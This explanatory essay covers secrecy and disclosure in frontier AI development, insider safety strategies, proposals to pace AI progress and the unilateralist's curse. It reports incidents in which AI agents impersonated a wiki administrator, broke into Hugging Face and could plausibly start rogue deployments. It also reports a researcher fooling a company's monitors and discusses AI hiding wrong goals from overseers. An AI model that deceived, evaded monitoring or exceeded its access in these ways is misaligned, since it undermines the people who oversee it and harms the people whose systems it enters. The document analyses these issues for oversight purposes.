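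Sutskever summarised the essay's concern about a "hard takeoff", an older name for a very fast takeoff. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he said, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes".

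The argument for secrecy is sound if its conditions hold, and it applies to weights, code and methods because those help someone build an AI. It gives no reason to hide what a system can do or how well its developer has tested it.

OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse. In 2023 it left the model's size and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI responded by publishing the 2016 exchange to show that Musk had agreed to the change. It has since released some models with downloadable weights, but not its most capable ones.

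Nick Bostrom made the more careful case in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), which considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. Near the arrival of advanced AI, however, openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors. The leader would then have less room for safety work, as in the racing model he developed with Armstrong and Shulman.

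Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. No developer has adopted this policy in full. The leading companies keep their methods secret, as his argument about competition would suggest, and they publish safety reports on their models. But they let outsiders supervise their plans much less than he recommended.

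MIRI went furthest, adopting a policy in 2018 of not publishing by default. Its director, Nate Soares, feared that its work might speed up dangerous AI, and he also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to publish. The policy was reasonable for a small group that expected a fast takeoff and thought it might find something dangerous, because publishing, unlike withholding, could not be undone.

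In 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had been keeping secret had made too little progress, and began to move away from it. By 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priorities, and in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book warning against building superintelligence. Secrecy had prevented outsiders from correcting the research or judging whether it had ever been dangerous enough to hide, though the episode doesn't show that secrecy made the research fail.

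### Kokotajlo's case against a secret project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would cause a race that the least careful developer would win. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025).

He expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for months while using it to automate further research. Its leaders would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder and lead the government to order them to stop. They would probably still tell the president, because a whistleblower could otherwise turn the White House against them. A president who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Nearly everyone else who could stop the project would not know about the AGI.

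Kokotajlo's first objection is that too few people would check whether the AI was trustworthy. He imagines a few dozen people doing this work, and an even smaller group of executives and officials deciding which of their warnings to take seriously. Those decision-makers might have to choose, for instance, whether to retrain a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, even if this took a lot of time and money and made the system perform much worse. People who had already approved the system would have a motive to believe it was safe. Some faults would be easy to notice, and the developer could fix them. But an AI with the wrong goals might hide them, and a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic once the AI was more capable than its overseers.

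Even if the AI were safe, the people controlling it would hold enormous power with no one to check them. Kokotajlo worries about ordinary temptations as well as deliberate coups. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one. He once thought the answer was to make sure good people built AGI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

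Secrecy would also fail to keep an AGI project hidden from rivals. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret AGI project whether or not the American public does. He also thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so announcing the project would do little to speed them up.

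The comparison with Soviet spying is persuasive for capability levels, since China could probably learn a project's rough progress from a few informants. It doesn't apply to countries and groups without good spies, and it would be a poor argument for publishing weights. Kokotajlo doesn't want to publish them. He proposes that the heads of AI companies promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies accept rules such as these:

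- Once its systems reach certain benchmark scores, a company publishes the best scores of its internal models.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
- The company publishes and updates a safety case, a document that explains why it believes it is not endangering the public.
- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

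If thirty people would otherwise check a model, adding ten thousand outsiders would multiply the number of people checking it by more than three hundred. The real gain would be smaller, because most outsiders would have less time and knowledge than the insiders. Kokotajlo guesses that his proposals would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the problem. He is less confident in the specific proposals than in the argument for them.

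### Would disclosure speed up rivals at home?

American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A domestic competitor could therefore learn something new from a disclosure even if China learned nothing. Competitors could use internal scores to see which research directions were working and to raise money. Outside access also creates a risk of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

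How much it matters that disclosure shrinks a leader's lead depends on how the leader would have used that lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and plans to spend three of those months on safety tests. Losing two months of its lead would still leave enough time for the tests, but losing four would force it to shorten them or risk losing first place. If the company never meant to slow down, a smaller lead doesn't reduce safety. A company that keeps its capabilities secret in the name of safety should therefore be able to say how it will use the time it gains.

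Limits on access would reduce the distillation problem. Answering a capped number of queries from ten thousand researchers would reveal much less than running an unrestricted service, and people or other AI systems could check a sample of the queries. Misuse is harder to prevent if safety researchers need a version without the usual refusals, since it may be hard to tell a researcher's dangerous request from a criminal's.

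The AI Futures Project has since proposed much more openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes and largely welcomes the project's *Plan A*, a deal under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, including research methods, and could run any experiment that one researcher could run. If the two countries then disliked something a developer was doing, they could agree to ban it. The deal would make this openness tolerable by limiting what a rival could do with a disclosed method. If countries shared their methods without such limits, they would cause the problem that Sutskever and Bostrom feared.

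### How large is the capability gap?

The case against secret projects is more urgent if companies already have capabilities that the public doesn't know about. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests a somewhat shorter delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) states that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited written reasoning, between February 16 and March 16. URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, states that none of these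 models was significantly more capable than the best ones that companies had publicly documented by May 19. Public knowledge had therefore roughly caught up within two to three months, assuming the companies shared their best models, for which METR relied on their word.

A company can tell the public what a model can do without releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The public knew roughly what the model could do, but most attackers wouldn't be able to use those abilities.

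As AI progress speeds up, the same delay in disclosure hides more of it, which adds to the temptation to race secretly in Fudenberg and Koh's models. At ten times the old pace, six weeks of secrecy would conceal as much progress as 60 weeks did before.

The delay could also grow. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would need fewer employees who might leak. It could monitor everything those systems did and erase their memories. Its data centres would still be visible to satellites, but a data centre running internal research looks much like one serving customers. An employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun might not be believed after years of hype. But a company that hid its best product would find it harder to raise the billions it needed, unless a government funded it or its older models earned enough.

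### What outside checkers can tell the public

Safety evidence from one AI company can be useful to others. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. In a separate exercise, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR could report both the weakness and its limits without giving instructions for an attack.

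Outside review has also caught weak reasoning. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too vague to reveal much about the overall risk. Kokotajlo expects a small group inside a secret project to miss errors of this kind.

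The evaluators' independence has limits, however. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave METR's pilot without the public finding out. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment.

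METR had clearer rights when it studied Anthropic's research speed in the autumn. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on the redactions. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is Bostrom's argument about competition, and it may well be correct for particular training methods. It is harder to accept for the overall speed of research, which governments need to know to judge how near a takeoff might be.

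*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Anthropic could have disclosed both without revealing any research methods.

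The conclusion of METR's study spread much further than the evidence could. Scripps News reported the doubling on the day METR published it, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the study led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Those people had to take the study's conclusion largely on trust.

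In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, calls for evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Cotra argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. And it lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets.

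Incidents are easier to disclose, since a developer can usually describe what went wrong without revealing how it trains its models. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. In May they began to imitate one of the site's administrators, once using a username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that the incident became public only around the start of September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months. If so, other developers went without a warning during that time that could have helped them look for the same behaviour.

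### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Sometimes a company cannot warn people about a danger without also helping those who would exploit it. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about such a case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

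The companies announced the weaknesses and said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the models had been able to find such weaknesses before the public knew.

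The US government heard about the discovery first and advised the companies on what to disclose and when. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the United States told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels. The public heard on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to the new standards and cited private disclosures by AI companies. The next day, the British agency's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use, but declined to name them.

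The partial disclosure was well justified, because system owners can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, while the details would greatly help an attacker. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those attacks affected no system in use. The company could therefore publish the details without putting anyone at immediate risk.

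The staggered announcements caused confusion, though. On November 30, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new standards, which independent cryptographers did not consider practical. Two days later the NSA warned about the old standards without explaining whether its warning was connected to the attack. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while rumours spread that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Bitcoin's price plunged. A clearer first announcement could have prevented some of this without revealing anything about the methods.

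It also matters that a government knew first, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and so has some interest in weaknesses that other countries have not fixed. There is no evidence that it delayed the warning for this reason, but people outside the US government could not check. System owners also still don't know which algorithms to replace first, and have to trust the companies' and governments' claim that the danger is not immediate.

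Secrecy is unlikely to protect those systems for long. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses independently within months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same, and other developers may soon make similar discoveries. The companies acknowledged in their statement that labs outside the United States are also doing this research. Withholding the methods gives defenders time to switch, and hospitals, banks and small governments will probably need more time than the two AI companies do.

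## Working inside AI companies and behind closed doors

Two AI companies and the US government decided what the public would learn about the weak cryptography and when. People who pursue an insider strategy want to help make such decisions, as employees or private advisers.

### Why a short takeoff favours insiders

Suppose a company's AI begins designing its own successor in March and is far beyond human ability by June. A legislator who hears about it in April will probably be too late to get a law passed. An employee who already has access to the company's systems and colleagues' trust can ask for another safety test the same afternoon. Anthropic warned in June that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anyone who believes this has a reason to look for a job at a leading developer now.

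The strength of the case for working inside an AI company depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose, for example, that a safety researcher inside a company does 10 units of good if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is slow, while building support among voters, unions and legislators does 1 unit if takeoff is fast and 8 if it is slow. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected good is 2 + 8p for the inside job and 8 − 7p for the outside work, so the inside job is better when p is above 40%.

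The threshold rises as more people make the same choice, because a company's thousandth safety researcher adds less than its tenth. If one more insider did only 4 units of good in a fast takeoff, p would have to be above 67%. Even people who are fairly confident of a fast takeoff should therefore want some of their allies to stay outside the companies.

### Ten employees with little power

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) makes a modest case for insiders. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, imagines a developer in a great hurry that doesn't take seriously the risk that its AI might work against it, though ten of its employees do. The company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them, so their safety measures can't require much from the company. They might get 3% of its computing power, and it will drop any measure that makes other people's work harder.

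Shlegeris thinks these ten could still reduce the danger substantially. They could collect evidence that persuades the company to take more care, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to produce an AI that people could trust with further safety work. Researchers outside the company could help by designing methods simple enough for ten people to implement. This argument is more robust than most arguments for insider strategies because it doesn't require the company's leaders to be good or the insiders to be powerful.

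Commenters on the essay doubted that the ten would achieve much. One thought that almost every useful safety measure would affect other people's work, though checking records of how staff use AI might affect it very little. The same commenter guessed that the group would get 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure. Others warned that the company could stop the ten from publishing their evidence, keep them away from risky projects, or decide that people with such worries cause trouble and stop hiring them.

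Another objection is that the ten could lose their influence during a fast takeoff, just when they had planned to use it. Once AI does most of the research, a company may need only a small group of trusted people and could hide its most advanced project from the rest of its staff.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has a more ambitious plan to change the industry by running one of its leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that Anthropic set out to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially and to get companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

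*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) explains how Amodei thinks Anthropic's practices spread to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

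Amodei admits that this strategy has a "real tension". A company can do more to get others to improve when it is in the lead, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the forum writer CA23 lists further arguments for and against the company. In its favor, commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 believes that the company is really racing to build the most capable AI it can control, after which it would use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

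The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even the "top" would be far from safe enough. Amodei himself says that a company can still set an example without being in the lead, though a less powerful one. Anthropic would therefore have to show that the extra influence it gains by leading outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. Amodei's recruitment story is evidence of that influence, but it is his own account and doesn't show how much Anthropic speeds up the race.

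### From a promise to pause to a plan to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to Lawfare, the company now says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

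Supporters of the change pointed out that the new policy has the company publish its risks, set out what the whole industry would need to do and bring in outside reviewers, all of which could help governments write laws. The argument about competitors is also serious, because a firm that slows down alone loses much more than firms that slow down together. Still, people had joined or defended Anthropic partly because of the old promise, and they could not enforce it. Any insider strategy that relies on a policy the employer can rewrite carries this risk.

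In the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, insiders at several AI companies tried a more public approach and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Sam Altman said that the break-in had made OpenAI pause its own model training, and that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt. Altman was responding to the break-in, so it is hard to tell how much the petition contributed.

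Amodei published his September essay a few weeks later and gave two reasons for slowing down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

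He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because safety researchers could not have learned much from models that could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
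2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. The other two steps need people outside the company, an important concession from someone who has put so much effort into an insider strategy.

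### Who should set the pace?

The strongest reply to the essay was *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) by Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He objects above all to letting the industry design its own regulation.

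Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors inside some banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government threatens them with heavy fines if they don't. Without that threat, he expects the company to win the evaluators over. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the evaluator earns that much too, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

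This objection is strong against voluntary evaluation but weaker against the law that Amodei also wants. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, but only because the company gave it access, and subject to the company's redactions. The evaluators are also pursuing an insider strategy, and they depend on the company they evaluate much as Shlegeris's ten employees depend on their employer.

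Chatbot subscribers had a different objection to letting companies decide among themselves. On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, made what amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

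The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could also use those talks to protect their profits. If the talks were private, outsiders would find it harder to tell which purpose they served.

### The White House Accord

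On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said at the signing that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended.

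Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei wrote more favourably that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If so, a practice that Anthropic had adopted in mid-September appeared within three weeks in an agreement covering its main American competitors. Defenders of insider strategies could reasonably call this a success, although the timing does not prove that Anthropic's example caused it.

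*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Karpf's objection applies here too, because a voluntary accord does not back an auditor's findings with fines.

### Fourteen days

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

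Anthropic chose a much shorter period for itself without waiting for the law. As an experiment, it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI until 14 days after training it.

Even a short wait could matter if takeoff is fast. In the earlier example of generations that take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the first ten take just under twelve months. If each generation has to wait 14 days before starting on its successor, ten waits add 140 days. Ten 90-day waits would add almost two and a half years. A fixed wait also keeps the time between generations from shrinking towards zero, which it would have to do for progress to accelerate without limit. The delay would be smaller if researchers could make good progress with the previous model during the wait.

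The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and was appalled by the result. He supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. He wants Anthropic to abandon the project, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

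In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses a model of AI progress to estimate that 14-day waits throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

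Lifland welcomes the experiment as useful practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely.

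According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before putting a new model to work on the next, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, shows how much pressure AI companies face from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on the next immediately.

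He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The security repairs may therefore matter more than the delay.

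These steps are about as much as anyone could expect from an insider strategy at a single company. Anthropic's head wanted a longer wait, but the company adopted one less than a quarter as long as the minimum he recommended for everyone.

### A draft law behind closed doors

Insiders also try to influence governments in private. In October, a draft federal AI safety bill leaked to the press. Anthropic had written it and shared it with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what its published ideas would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language.

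In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that a company's draft anchors later negotiations, so a weak draft can do harm even if the company would accept a stronger one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz also judged that the draft would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

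Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies often send draft text to legislators, and Anthropic may have changed its mind or compromised. But people who had worked for the state laws could not object to the draft until it leaked. They now have some reason to doubt that the company asks for the same things in private as it does in public, even if it does.

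### Who believes the warnings?

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported the statement's main complaint, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week. Amodei's second essay gives his general answer to such criticism, that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and that a careful company at the front can make the others more careful.

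Other critics go further and treat the warnings themselves as a sales technique. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's "marketing department". James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as workers under algorithmic surveillance. He also criticises insider strategies. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good by careful calculation, have taken jobs in AI companies and government, and O'Sullivan thinks their ideas have spread more through money and access than through expert agreement. In his view, safety teams give companies moral cover for rapid development.

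In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to those companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

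The survey is good evidence that the worry did not come from company marketing, but it does not measure whether people trust those who voice it. Karpf, Trent and O'Sullivan offer opinions and arguments, which do not establish how many trade unionists, civil rights campaigners, AI ethics researchers or conservatives share their distrust, or whether jobs inside AI companies caused it. The signatures on the November statement show that distrust of Anthropic reaches across opposing camps, but people who choose to sign are not a representative sample. Insider strategies therefore plausibly lead to a loss of trust, but its size is unknown.

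A paid position at an AI company can complicate a warning about AI. According to Trent, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI developers sincerely think the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, so Anthropic's staff can evidently say alarming things and keep their jobs.

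Amodei's response was less helpful. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026), recounts a television interview in which Amodei said Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Viewers who wanted to know how dangerous the technology was instead heard a dispute about which company the warning concerned.

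### Stay, leave or stop together

Alexander also started the autumn's main argument about whether worried employees should stay. His essay *Against SURA* opposes a strategy of "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people leave a reckless company, or a company stops its work, and publicly explain why. Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes Alexander as most favoring a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

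If neither seems possible yet, Alexander wants to keep open what he calls plan C. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies build the largest lead they can, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, work on safety, and release their AI at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

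Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as a crude plan for one's own side to win the race. He asks what would happen if everyone acted this way. Several companies and countries believe they are the good ones, and if each of them builds up a lead for that reason, the result is a race. Buterin thinks AI insiders have moved from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones. Believing in a fast takeoff encourages this, because a small group can agree within weeks, while a large coalition may need years. If the takeoff turns out to be slow, the small group will need allies it never tried to win over.

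Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), puts the burden of proof on those who stay, because they are helping to build something that might kill everyone. He also thinks public resignations are an effective way to raise the alarm. Shlegeris's argument suggests that whether to stay depends on the company. A reply below his essay argues that safety staff usually shouldn't leave a developer that has very few of them, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would carry on the work.

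A company can also pause temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one leading developer halt its capability research on its own terms and move the staff to safety work and products. If no other developer followed, it could start training again. The company would lose part of its lead, but it would show competitors and governments that its offer to pause was serious. Anthropic currently offers to pause only if others do so at the same time, and Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to obtain than a pause. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

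## Why too many act when anyone can act alone: the unilateralist's curse

An employee who leaks a document, a company that pauses on its own and a developer that trains a dangerous model can all go ahead without anyone else's agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that people in such positions take harmful steps too often, even when they all want what is best for everyone. If any one of several people can take a step alone, whether it happens depends on the person who thinks most highly of it, and that person has probably overestimated it. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

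One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of N people who could do it has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people who each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the harmful act happens is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

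Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. Suppose the act's true value is −1. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. A person therefore acts by mistake when they overestimate the act's value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one does |
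|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and estimates are too low as often as they are too high. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overvalued the item. The opposite mistake, where nobody takes a beneficial action, is rare. If the act were worth +1, all five people would have to underestimate it badly for nobody to act, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening.

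The same arithmetic applies to building AI. Imagine that five developers could each train a system that would do more harm than good. If one of them decides never to do so, the chance that somebody trains it falls only from 58% to 50%. The curse adds to the racing pressures that developers already face from rivals and the pursuit of profit.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

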